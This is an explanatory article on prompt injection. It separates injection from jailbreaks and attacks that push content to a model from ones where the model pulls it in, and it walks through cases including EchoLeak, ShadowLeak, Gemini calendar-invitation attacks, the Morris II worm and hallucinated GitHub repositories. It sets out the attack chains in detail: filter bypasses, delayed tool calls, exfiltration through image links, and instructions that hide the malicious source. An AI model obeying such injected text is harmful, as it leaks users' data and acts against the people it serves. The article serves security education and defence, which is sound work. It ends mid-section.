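# Prompt injection, and the difference between pushing malicious content at a model and a model pulling it in

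## What is prompt injection, and how does it differ from a jailbreak?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The attacker writes text that ends up in the model's input and makes the model behave in ways the software's developer or user does not want. The attacker does not need to break into a server or steal a password.

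That text can reach a model in two ways. In a push attack, the attacker sends it to a particular model or victim, for example by chat, email or calendar invitation. In a pull attack, the attacker publishes it, say on a web page or in a code repository, and an AI system with search or download tools fetches it.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words represented as whole numbers, and computes which token is likely to come next. Software adds that token to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The text the model is given at each step is its context. The model computes each prediction using only this context and the weights it learned in training.

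Several people usually contribute to the text a model receives. The developer writes a system prompt, which says what the application is for and what it should refuse. The user types a request. The application may add outside material such as an email, a web page or a search result. Code called a chat template then joins these parts into a single sequence, with special marker tokens that label each part as coming from the developer, the user or a tool. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that only these markers separate the parts. The model uses the same mechanism to process a stranger's email and the developer's instructions.

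The labels therefore work only as well as models are trained to respect them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user's messages, and the model may use text from a tool as information but should not follow instructions in it. A model with this training ignores many crude injection attempts, but it has only learned the ranking, and nothing enforces it. An operating system that denies a program access to a file does so every time, however the request is phrased, while a model follows its ranking with some probability that changes with the wording of the input.

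Ye and colleagues tested how strongly labels affect the role a model internally assigns to text. They took ordinary web text, wrapped identical passages in each of five labels (system, user, the model's own reasoning, its answer to the user, tool output) and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the label's effect on those activations. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening and found that it classified the model's reasoning passages by their style rather than their labels. On average, it gave these passages an 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as user text. In that last case, it gave them only a 2% probability of being user text.

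That result comes from one conversation on one open model, gpt-oss-20b, but Ye and colleagues found much the same elsewhere for the case that matters most for security. In three of the models they tested, text that sounded like a user's request but was labelled as tool output still scored between 79% and 88% as user text. These scores measure activations rather than behaviour. To test the link between the two, they took attack texts that imitated a model's reasoning and had another model rephrase them, keeping the argument but removing the characteristic style. The share of attacks that worked fell from 61% to 10%.

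### One turn of an agent loop

A chatbot that follows instructions in a stranger's text will print something it should not have, but an agent can do more damage. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, can call tools such as web search, a file system or a terminal, and reads the results. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool call as the structured output with which the model selects a tool and fills in its arguments. The surrounding application reads the call, runs the operation and returns the result to the model.

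Simon Willison's (2025) collected posts, *Prompt injection*, include a good everyday example of the loop. A user asks an email assistant to find the latest message with a travel itinerary, pull out the flight number and forward it to the user's partner.

1. The application builds the context from the system prompt, which describes the tools for searching and sending mail, and the user's request.
2. The model produces a line or two of reasoning, a plan to search first and send afterwards.
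3. The model outputs a call to the search tool, with a query as its argument.
4. The application runs the search and appends the messages it found to the context.
5. The model runs again over the longer context and outputs a call to the sending tool, with the flight number and the partner's address. The application sends the mail, appends a confirmation, and the loop continues until the model produces a final answer.

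Anyone can put text into the search result by sending the user an email. The application cannot keep that text away from the model, because the model has to read the message to find the flight number. Suppose one message contains an order to send the latest sales figures to an outside address. That order then appears after the user's request in the same sequence. Dong and colleagues note that it may change which tool the model selects, what arguments it supplies or how it interprets later results. Because the agent carries its history from step to step, text from one search is normally still there when the model chooses its later actions.

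The harm from prompt injection depends on the tools the model can use. In another of Willison's examples, a translation service starts to talk like a pirate, which harms nobody. An assistant with access to confidential mail could do much more damage. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), offers designers the rule of thumb that the impact is the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools.

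### How the attack got its name

In May 2022, Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI as "command injection". The same month, a Twitter user asked whether services built on OpenAI's GPT-3 model were vulnerable to something like the injection attacks used against databases, and called this "prompt injection".

The wider discussion began that September, when Riley Goodside posted a series of examples, which Willison (2022) wrote up in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a passage into French, but the passage contained an instruction to print a jeering phrase instead, and GPT-3 printed the phrase. He then added a warning to the prompt that the passage might contain directions meant to trick the model, and told it to translate regardless. GPT-3 still printed the phrase. Willison proposed "prompt injection" as the obvious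 name and showed that the same technique could make the model print the developer's own prompt, which he could imagine being a future start-up's trade secret.

On 15 September, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work. Users got it to disclose its instructions and to post a threat against the president. A day later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably.

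Academic work followed within the year. In *AgentVisor*, a study of defences, Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) credit Perez and Ribeiro (2022) with the technique of injecting text that tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions. They still include it among the seven standard attacks they test against. In most of these early cases, the attacker typed the text straight into the application. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues put the injected text in web pages and other material that a model reads on someone else's behalf.

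### Direct and indirect injection

The main division in the field is between direct and indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes the model's prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts text in outside content that the model reads while doing a task for someone else.

Ying and colleagues put this formally, and a simplified version of their notation is useful. An agent's next tool call *T* depends on four inputs:

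*T* = *A*(*S*, *U*, *H*, *C*)

Here *A* is the agent, *S* the system prompt, *U* the user's request, *H* the history of earlier steps and *C* the outside content. Direct injection adds hostile text to *U*, while indirect injection adds it to *C* and leaves *U* unchanged. The chat template joins all the inputs into one sequence before the model runs, so a defender can't simply block instructions from *C*, even though the notation lists it separately.

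Standards bodies make roughly the same distinction. Ye and colleagues sort attacks by whether the text comes in through the user's channel or a tool's, which they match to the direct and indirect classes in the 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation whose risk list many developers work from, defines injection as a whole much more broadly. According to the trade publication SC Media, OWASP counts any user prompt that alters a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. This covers both a user who tells a chatbot to drop its safety rules and an instruction hidden in data the model pulls from a public source. OWASP's 2023 text tied the term closely to jailbreaks, and its 2025 text separated direct from indirect injection more clearly.

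OWASP defines prompt injection by its effect alone. The definition does not require an attacker, so it would seem to include a harmless document that happened to make a model behave in unintended ways. This is fine for a developer's checklist but too loose for working out how attackers operate.

The 2026 edition of OWASP's list keeps prompt injection first, ahead of sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The ranking reflects practitioners' concerns rather than measured damage. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that recorded incidents are still relatively few.

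### Three tests for telling a jailbreak from an injection

A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model break its own safety rules, and the user usually writes it. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, defines a jailbreak by its goal of obtaining outputs that the model should withhold. The entry also covers altering the model's weights, which involves no injection.

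Willison calls an attack prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted and untrusted text. In practice, most cases can be identified as prompt injection or a jailbreak by asking who the attacker is, whose rules the attack breaks, and who gets hurt.

| | Jailbreak | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Usually the user | The user of an application | An outsider who need not have access to the application |
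| Rules broken | The model maker's safety rules | The application developer's instructions | The user's request, and often the developer's instructions too |
| Who is harmed | The model maker's reputation, or people whom the output helps to hurt | The developer | The user, or whoever runs the application |

In a plain jailbreak, a user might ask a chatbot how to make an illegal drug and add text, written in the style of the model's own reasoning, saying that answering is permissible. Ye and colleagues tested this approach on a benchmark of harmful requests and found that absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones. Here the user is the attacker, the model's maker set the rule against answering, and any victims are people with no connection to the conversation.

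David C gives a simple example of indirect injection. A recruiter's software asks a model to score each CV against a job's requirements, and one candidate hides text in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The candidate never interacts directly with the recruiter's system. The attack breaks the recruiter's rule and mostly harms the recruiter, though better candidates also lose out. Approving a job applicant doesn't violate any safety rule, so a filter that looks for dangerous content has nothing to detect.

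Some attacks are both prompt injections and jailbreaks. In spring 2023, somebody put up a web page aimed at Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which could run in a sidebar of the Edge browser and read whatever page was open in the browser. Text on the page brought back "Sydney", a persona that Microsoft had been trying to suppress, and directed it to answer any message, however unethical. This was an indirect injection because the text came in with outside content, and it was also a jailbreak because it overrode Microsoft's own rules. The page openly invited people to open the sidebar and talk to Sydney, so visitors who accepted were knowingly taking part in the attack, while anyone who had merely left the sidebar open was a victim of it.

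People can disagree about whether an attack has broken any rule at all. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by switching them off for every customer. Anthropic understood the reason to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. Willison (2026) gathered the accounts as they came out. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic had shown the government's report, said that testers gave the model deliberately insecure code and asked for a security review, which the model refused to do. When they asked it to fix the code instead, it did, and through several manual steps they turned the output into scripts that test the patches. Anthropic called this a potential narrow jailbreak. Moussouris thought the model had worked as intended, because defenders need it to fix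 bugs. Whoever was right, this was not indirect injection, because the testers were the users and no outsider had slipped text into anyone's session.

### What turns on the choice of words

Many people use the terms differently. OWASP's definition counts a user's jailbreak as a kind of direct injection. Sander Schulhoff (2024) writes in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* that he had always considered jailbreaking a subset of prompt injection until a conversation on X changed his mind. Ye and colleagues take a middle position, counting a chat jailbreak as prompt injection only if its text impersonates something with more authority, such as the system prompt.

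There is a decent case for grouping prompt injection with jailbreaking and looking for an explanation that covers both. As Willison concedes, many chat applications keep part of their safety rules in the system prompt, so a user who overrides that prompt is injecting and jailbreaking at the same time. The two attacks also seem to exploit the same weakness. The forged reasoning that got harmful answers out of chatbots also worked when Ye and colleagues hid it in a web page and let an agent read it. In more than half the attempts, the agent uploaded a file of secrets to a remote server.

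Treating prompt injection and jailbreaking as the same problem still has drawbacks for defenders. In Willison's example, a company buys a "prompt injection" detector trained on jailbreaks. It may well catch a user trying to coax out a napalm recipe, but it may also miss an email asking the assistant to forward the sales figures, since that request looks like ordinary office work and is harmful only because of who wrote it. Willison also complains that the confusion draws prompt injection into arguments about censorship. People who want models without safety filters dismiss the whole subject, although presumably they don't want an assistant to send their password resets to strangers either.

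The distinction also matters because only prompt injection involves a choice between push and pull. A jailbreaker types to the model directly, but someone attacking another person's agent has to get text into its context, either by pushing it there or by waiting for the agent to fetch it.

### Where the comparison with SQL injection breaks down

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on databases. Applications query databases in a language called SQL, and a careless application builds its query by pasting whatever the user typed, such as a username, into the middle of a command. An attacker can type a "username" that ends the command early and adds another, and the database runs both. Willison saw the same error in GPT-3 applications. In a 2025 talk titled *The Lethal Trifecta*, he still called combining trusted instructions with untrusted input the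 original sin of AI engineering.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The application sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the username separately, so the database treats the username only as a value, whatever characters it contains. In 2022 Willison hoped for an equivalent, a model that would accept instructions in one field and data in another. A reader told him that OpenAI already sold a model with those two fields, and that injection through the data field still worked. By April 2023 he had added a note that the idea looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

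The cruder remedies from database work failed as well. Goodside tried putting the untrusted text in quotation marks according to a strict data format, but Brian Mastenbrook found a way past it. An online course made in partnership with OpenAI recommended marking off the untrusted text with delimiters. Willison defeated that in May 2023 without altering the delimiters. His text contained what looked like the finished answer to the developer's task, followed by a new task, and the model went on to the new task. The same text would be harmless to a database because it contains no characters with special meaning, but a language model has no list of such characters for a defender to escape.

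This is roughly why David C thinks the comparison is dangerous. In a database, he argues, an instruction is something the engine does and data is something it stores or uses in a query, so the fix for SQL injection enforces an existing distinction. A language model has no such distinction and only predicts the next token. Training it to prefer its instructions, or marking some text as data, tries to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. He worries that experienced web developers hear "injection", assume a fix exists, and build accordingly. SQL injection peaked around 2010, when SQL was already a core part of many websites but few had dealt with the risk, and it took a decade of breaches to get better defaults. He expects a similar wave if developers now put language models into most applications on the assumption that prompt injection has a fix.

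He suggests comparing prompt injection to the "confused deputy" instead of code injection. The older term describes a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he says a language model is *inherently* confusable, so they should limit what it can do and perhaps not use one where the remaining risk is intolerable.

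David C's claim that no distinction exists inside the model is slightly too strong. Ye and colleagues could train a classifier to read the labels from the model's activations, so the labels do leave a trace, and models trained on the instruction hierarchy resist many simple injections. But the style of the text can override that trace when the two conflict, and the attacker chooses the style. David C still seems right that current models offer resistance but no guarantee, which is what matters for security. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, said much the same in October 2025, when he called prompt injection an unsolved security problem at the launch of the company's browser agent.

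A defence that usually works but offers no guarantee is less useful in security than elsewhere, because attackers deliberately search for the inputs that get through. For this reason, Willison often calls 99% a failing grade. Parameterised queries let an application accept a username from anyone without risking SQL injection, but developers who build on a language model have to consider whose text enters the context, however carefully they write the prompt.

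## How does an attacker push malicious content at a model?

The simplest way to push text at a model is to type it into the application. Anyone who can use the application can try this, and it sometimes works. In November 2024, a player of Freysa, an online game in which an AI agent guarded a cryptocurrency wallet, posed as an administrator and got the agent to hand over $47,000. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) call this the first real-world financial impact of such an attack in *The Promptware Kill Chain*.

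An attacker who types malicious instructions into an application mostly harms whoever runs it, such as a shop whose chatbot grants an unauthorised discount. An attacker who wants to read a stranger's email has to use the stranger's assistant, which usually answers only its owner. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, takes questions only from an organisation's own staff.

Alternatively, the attacker can send the text somewhere the victim's assistant will read it. Email, calendar invitations and shared documents all work, as do the forms and queues businesses use to receive messages from outsiders. Brodt and colleagues' catalogue of attacks includes one that got into Salesforce's Agentforce through a website form for sales enquiries, and another that got into the coding assistant Cursor through a ticket in Jira, a program for tracking software tasks. These injections are indirect but still push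 attacks, because the attacker delivers the text to a particular recipient.

### What a delivered attack needs

An attacker who wants an office worker's assistant to leak a confidential file first needs an address to send malicious content to. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistants, assuming that the attacker knew the victim's email address and could send things to it. The address of a sales form or support queue is easy to find because the company publishes it.

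The message then has to reach a channel the assistant reads. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds by email, so a stranger's invitation may never reach the calendar. Nassi and colleagues think most people keep the default setting, but they offer no survey to support this. They also point out that a spouse, boss or colleague may already count as a known sender.

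A malicious message in a mailbox does nothing until the application puts it into the model's context. Usually the victim causes this by asking about recent mail or upcoming meetings. Nassi and colleagues half-jokingly call their attack "1/2-click" because the victim has to ask something, but people ask such things several times a day. If the assistant searches a large mailbox, the attacker's message must also be among the few that the search returns. Some software processes messages without waiting for a request. Apple Intelligence, for example, summarises notifications as they arrive, and Nassi and colleagues expect attackers to exploit this kind of automatic processing.

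The malicious text also has to get past filters. Ordinary mail filters check for spam and malware, and a plain-text email with no attachment contains little for them to flag. Some assistants add a classifier to detect injected instructions, and the model may have learned to ignore commands in outside material.

Finally, the assistant needs tools or data worth misusing. To steal a file, the attacker needs an assistant that can read the file and some way to get its contents out. An ordinary email assistant may provide both. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) describes an assistant that drafts replies using other documents from the user's mailbox. A hostile sender can influence which documents the assistant retrieves and what it writes, and then receives the reply. Requiring the user to approve the draft does not reliably prevent the leak.

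### Calendar invitations and Google's assistants

Nassi and colleagues tested this route in early 2025 on Gemini's web and mobile applications and on Google Assistant. They call such attacks targeted promptware. Promptware is input delivered through a prompt and designed to behave like malware inside an application that uses a language model. In most of their demonstrations, they put the injected text in the title of a calendar invitation. When the victim asked about upcoming events, the assistant fetched that title along with the week's other meetings.

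Google had built some protection into Gemini. One model, the orchestrator, talked to the user and planned the work, while separate agents handled the calendar, email, home devices and so on. Only the orchestrator could start another agent, so an agent that had just read a hostile invitation could not open a window in the user's home by itself. But the calendar agent's answer, including the invitation's title, went into the orchestrator's context. The injected instructions were to act later in the conversation, for instance when the user said thank you. When the user did, the orchestrator called the home agent. Brodt and colleagues explain that this delay gets around designs that stop an agent from changing its plan immediately after it reads untrusted data.

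The researchers used only their own accounts and homes. They opened a window, switched on a boiler, deleted a calendar event, started a Zoom video stream of the user and sent the titles of six meetings to an outside server. The attacks that launched other apps worked only on Android phones.

The study lists 14 attack scenarios, but the evidence for them is uneven. The disinformation scenario relies on an earlier demonstration by others, and the claims that phishing and a self-spreading worm would be possible rest on the results of the study's other attacks. The study reports no success rates, so it shows that these attacks could work on a real product but not how often.

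Their headline finding is that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk. To get there, they adapted a security standard from the car industry and scored each attack from 0 to 3 on six factors, with higher scores for easier attacks. A typical invitation attack scored as follows:

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 | A laptop or phone is enough |
| Expertise | 2 | The attacker needs roughly a computing degree |
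| Window of opportunity | 3 | The attack can happen at any time |
| Knowledge | 2 | The attacker needs the victim's email address |
| Preparation | 3 | It takes less than a day |
| User interaction | 2 | The user makes a common request |

The average is 15/6 = 2.5, and a score of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely". One point less on any factor would have lowered the average to 2.33, which is only "likely". These scores also measure how easy an attack would be, and many people may not attempt an attack just because it is easy. Still, the low requirements are hard to dispute, and they contradict the common belief that attacking AI systems takes specialist knowledge and expensive hardware.

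The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Google expanded the set of sensitive actions that need the user's confirmation, improved its removal of suspicious links and deployed a classifier to filter out injected instructions. Google says it tested these defences by rerunning the original attacks and many variations. The changes Google lists make it harder for the text to influence the model, or for the model to do damage afterwards, but none of them stops a stranger's invitation from arriving.

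### EchoLeak and Microsoft 365 Copilot

The EchoLeak attack targeted company data and needed only one email. Aim Labs, the research arm of the security company Aim Security, discovered it in January 2025. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the team got past one safeguard after another.

Microsoft had a classifier to keep injected instructions away from Copilot's model, but it let Aim's email through. The email never mentioned an AI or an assistant, and its instructions seemed to be meant for the human recipient. Such an email is hard for any such filter to catch, because ordinary office mail is full of requests to look things up and send them on.

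The email then had to come up in a search. Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): it searches the user's mail, files and chats for relevant passages and adds them to the context before it answers. Such systems often represent each passage as a point in a mathematical space, with similar meanings close together, and retrieve the points nearest the user's question. A short email about one subject would be a single point that only a narrow range of questions would retrieve, so Aim wrote a long email covering many office topics, expecting the system to split it into separate passages. The team didn't know how Copilot's search worked internally, but the email came up in answers on various topics.

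Once the email was in the context, its instructions told Copilot to find the most sensitive information there and put it in a web address. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but its filter missed links written in an alternative notation. Aim used that notation for an image, because browsers load images without a click. The browser would load images only from approved domains, so the team routed the request through an approved Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses. The stolen text reached the attacker's server in the image request.

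"Zero-click" here means the victim clicks on nothing malicious, but *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) still assumes the victim sometimes asks Copilot a question. The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it as a source, so the victim would have had trouble noticing anything wrong.

Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and the details came out on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral mention changes that strip the overlooked link format and embedded images from content arriving from outside, and say that Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used the attack on a customer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists two severity scores for the flaw, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from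 the US National Vulnerability Database.

EchoLeak's real advance over an earlier attack on Copilot was that the user no longer had to click a link. Johann Rehberger's *Trust No AI* (2024) describes the earlier flaw, from February 2024, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. Willison (2025) saw EchoLeak as an extended variant of something researchers had already found in a dozen products, including Copilot. Ravia calls EchoLeak the first practical attack on an LLM application that adversaries could weaponise, but that seems too strong, and Aim had a product to sell against such attacks.

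A similar attack, ShadowLeak, worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The attacker hid instructions in an email for the agent to look for sensitive messages and visit a web address that included what it found. The request came from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's computer, so a company monitoring its own machines might not detect it. The researchers reported ShadowLeak in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

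### An email that copies itself

An attacker can reach people beyond their own mailing list with a worm, a message that each victim sends on to others. Greshake and colleagues sketched this in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), where they gave a mock-up assistant an email with instructions to send the same email to every contact. The assistant looked up the contacts and prepared the messages.

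Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, developed the idea into Morris II, named after a worm that spread across the internet in 1988. They designed it for email assistants that use RAG and answer messages automatically. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Self-Propagating Worm Created to Target Generative AI Systems*, the assistant's search had to retrieve the worm's message when a new email came in, the model had to copy the message into its output, and the message had to trigger a harmful action. The automatic reply then carried the copy to another person's mailbox, where that person's assistant could retrieve it.

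In tests, Morris II stole data from emails, sent spam, and got past some of the protections in ChatGPT and Gemini. The researchers ran it in test environments rather than on a publicly available email assistant, as Western Balkans University's *Here Come the AI Worms* notes, so no vendor had a vulnerable email product to patch. The researchers proposed a detector that compares the model's inputs with its outputs and looks for signs of copying. Brodt and colleagues point out that this limits the spread only after the first infection.

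It is unclear how far a worm like this would spread through real mailboxes. It needs many people to have similar assistants that send replies without anyone checking them. *AgentWorm* (2026), a later study of self-spreading attacks, says that no previous work had shown a fully autonomous attack, from first infection to repeated spread, in a production-scale system.

### Injection as the first of seven stages

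In all three attacks, getting text into the context was only the beginning. Brodt and colleagues, who include Nassi and the security writer Bruce Schneier, describe the whole process as a "kill chain", a term security analysts use for the stages of an intrusion. Theirs has seven:

1. **Initial access:** the injected text enters the model's context.
2. **Privilege escalation:** the text gets the model past its safety training or the developer's restrictions, often with a jailbreak.
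3. **Reconnaissance:** the text makes the model look for files, tools and other useful things within reach.
4. **Persistence:** the text remains somewhere that will bring it back into the context, such as a mailbox or the assistant's long-term memory.
5. **Command and control:** the compromised application keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker.
6. **Lateral movement:** the attack spreads to other agents, applications, devices or users.
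7. **Action on objective:** the application does the harm the attacker wanted, such as stealing data.

An attack can skip stages. Reconnaissance is unnecessary if the attacker already knows the application, and command and control needs persistence first. Brodt and colleagues classify the three attacks roughly like this:

| Stage | Calendar invitations | EchoLeak | Morris II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Invitation | Email | Email |
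| Privilege escalation | Delayed tool call | Outside email mixed with internal data | Role-play jailbreak |
| Reconnaissance | None | None | None |
| Persistence | Calendar entry | Stored email | Stored email |
| Command and control | None | None | None |
| Lateral movement | Other apps on the device | None | Copies in outgoing email |
| Action on objective | Home devices and surveillance | Data theft | Data theft and spam |

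A review covered 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three from 2023 reached four stages, compared with seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and early 2026. The total is 22, although the review's abstract gives the number as "at least twenty-one". No attack had more than five stages, and only two achieved command and control through prompts alone. In one, researchers planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made ChatGPT repeatedly check a GitHub page for new orders.

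The trend is probably real, since assistants have gained memory and more tools over that period, but the counts are imprecise. An email is counted as persistent just because it stays in the mailbox, and it is debatable whether EchoLeak involved privilege escalation in the sense of a jailbreak. Most of the entries are researchers' demonstrations, so they partly reflect what researchers chose to try.

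The kill chain is more useful as a reminder that a defender has several chances to stop an attack. EchoLeak required a model that would follow injected instructions, a gap in the link filter, and a Teams service the attacker could use. Microsoft's vulnerability record, which GCVE reproduces, classifies the flaw as a failure to neutralise special elements in output. That describes the link problem better than it describes a model following instructions in an email.

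### What the attacker gets from choosing the victim

Some attacks make sense only against a particular person. Nassi and colleagues imagine a burglar opening a window, a boss tracking an employee's location and an obsessive fan filming a celebrity. The burglar, for example, needs the window to open in a house they can reach. Knowing the victim also helps, because the attacker has the right address and their messages may pass checks on unknown senders.

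The attacker can also choose when to deliver the content, for example just before a trip or a company announcement. But the text takes effect only when the assistant reads it, and the attacker doesn't fully control when that happens. Sending an invitation for a particular week gives the attacker some influence over the timing, since the assistant will probably fetch it when the victim asks about that week's events.

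An attacker who knows the target can also tailor the content to it. Nassi and colleagues wrote their text for Gemini and the tools it could call, so the attack didn't have to start by exploring an unfamiliar system. Tailoring the content to the person's habits may help less than expected. Ravia considered studying a victim to predict what they would ask Copilot, but thought the email would then have a relatively poor chance of being retrieved, and Aim's email covered many topics instead.

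Nassi and colleagues point out that sending the same email to more people takes little extra work. But the attacker still needs an address for each new victim and a channel that the victim's assistant reads. The worm partly avoids this requirement by spreading to its victims' correspondents, though the attacker then can't choose who those are. Some agents don't read any channel that an attacker can send messages to. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* that many LLM applications take in outside content only from the internet. A coding agent that never opens an inbox, for example, can't receive a malicious email.

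## What changes when the model fetches the malicious content itself?

A coding agent without an inbox still reads a lot of text written by strangers. It searches the web, opens documentation, downloads software packages and copies code from public repositories. In a pull attack, the attacker publishes malicious content in one of these places, and the agent fetches it with its own tools. The attacker doesn't need the victim's address and may not know who the victim is until the attack has worked.

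### From an ordinary request to the attacker's files

GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, provides a simple example. The address of a GitHub project contains the owner's name and the project's name. People usually remember the project and not the owner, as Spira and colleagues point out, so they ask a coding agent for the project by name and leave it to fill in the rest. An attack can then go like this:

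1. The attacker publishes a repository at an address that agents are likely to request, with malicious content in its files.
2. A user asks an agent to download a popular project.
3. The agent chooses a source. It may search the web and pick a result, or it may produce an owner's name from what the model learned in training. Here it picks the attacker's repository.
4. The agent runs the download command, which puts the attacker's files on the user's machine.
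5. The agent reads the files. In Spira and colleagues' tests, some assistants opened the project's README, its introductory file, straight after the download. Others opened it only when the user asked something like how to run the project.
6. The agent acts on what it has read, for example by running a script.

A push attack has no equivalent of step 3. A stranger's invitation to a Gemini user is already in the calendar when the assistant reads it. The assistant may still have to retrieve the right item, as Copilot did with Aim Labs' email, but someone had already decided that it should read that mailbox. In a pull attack, the agent picks a source from the whole internet while it works on the request, and the attack fails unless the agent picks the attacker's source.

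The attacker's main difficulty is therefore the arrival rate, the share of opportunities in which their content enters the agent's context. Spira and colleagues describe a trade-off in which anyone can put up a web page but few agents will visit it, while changing a page that many agents visit typically requires breaking into a secured server. They got around this by registering addresses that models hallucinate when users ask for popular projects.

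Sometimes the user chooses the source, for example by pasting in a full web address, and the agent only has to fetch the page. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a security analysis of eight coding agents, covers both this case and the one where the agent chooses, by assuming an adversary who waits until "the user or agent inadvertently retrieves malicious data". Both are pull attacks because the agent does the fetching, but if the user supplies the address, the attacker has to fool a person.

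### Where the terms come from

Spira and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their July 2026 paper that earlier attacks "push" adversarial prompts through channels such as email, while theirs gets applications to "pull" them from the internet. Elsewhere in the paper they mostly write about targeted and untargeted attacks.

Attackers who push malicious content at a model usually have a particular victim in mind, and those who wait for a model to pull it in usually don't, but there are exceptions. Someone who emails the same malicious text to a million addresses is pushing it without caring who the victims are. An attacker can also target one company by publishing a page about a program that only that company uses, then waiting for a model to fetch it.

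A publisher can also target one kind of agent. In July 2026, Willison wrote about a site by Ayush Paul that got Claude to leak a user's name, home city and employer. The site showed the malicious text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude's page-fetching tool, so other visitors were less likely to spot it. Anthropic has since fixed the vulnerability.

Sources don't yet agree on the terms. TechRadar's *Top AI tools such as OpenClaw and Github Copilot can be hijacked* describes the earlier attacks as pull-based and the new one as a combination of pull and push, with push meaning something like code injection. This is nearly the reverse of what Spira and colleagues wrote. The Hacker News' *New HalluSquatting Attack Could Trick AI Coding Assistants Into Installing Botnet Malware* (2026) calls the attack indirect injection, which is correct but doesn't distinguish it from injection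 through a malicious email.

Greshake and colleagues had drawn a similar distinction in 2023. In *Not what you've signed up for*, they listed four ways to deliver an injection:

- **Passive** methods rely on retrieval. The attacker puts text on a website, in a social media post or in public code, and may use search-engine tricks to promote it.
- **Active** methods deliver the text to the model, for example in an email that a personal assistant or an automated spam detector will process.
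- **User-driven** methods get a person to enter the text. In one example, a website adds a malicious prompt to whatever a visitor copies from it, and the visitor pastes the result into ChatGPT.
- **Hidden** methods make the text harder to detect. For example, a short injection can tell the model to fetch a longer one, or the attacker can put the text in an image.

"Pull" and "push" are partly new names for "passive" and "active". But "passive" describes an attacker who waits, while "pull" describes an agent fetching the content. This difference matters more now than it did in 2023, when Greshake and colleagues mainly studied search chatbots, code completion and early assistants. A current coding agent can choose a repository, download it and run its code in response to a single request. Calling this a pull draws attention to the choice of source, where a defender could step in before the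 model has read anything malicious.

Spira and colleagues also ask how many victims an attacker can reach without controlling a popular site. Greshake and colleagues had warned that indirect injection could affect millions of users, but their categories don't distinguish popular pages from pages that nobody visits.

### How push and pull fit with direct and indirect injection

Push and pull describe how the content reaches the model, not who writes the prompt, so they can be combined with direct and indirect injection:

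| | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
| **Push** | The attacker types into a company's chatbot | The attacker sends the user an email or calendar invitation |
| **Pull** | Nearly empty; a rules file in a downloaded repository comes closest | The attacker publishes a page, package or repository, and the agent fetches it |

Direct pull attacks barely exist because an attacker who can write the prompt has no reason to wait for the agent to fetch anything. One exception, the rules file, is hard to classify. Many coding agents look in a project's folder for a file that describes how its developers want the agent to work, and add that file to every request. Spira and colleagues put malicious rules files for several assistants in their test repository. Lee and colleagues count such a file as direct injection because its text goes in as instructions, unlike a web page that the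 agent merely consults. One could also call it indirect injection, since the attacker never writes the user's request. Either way, the application itself presents the attacker's text to the model as guidance to follow.

User-driven injection isn't a pull attack, even if the text came from a website, because a person copied the text into the prompt and the agent fetched nothing.

### Cases that are hard to place

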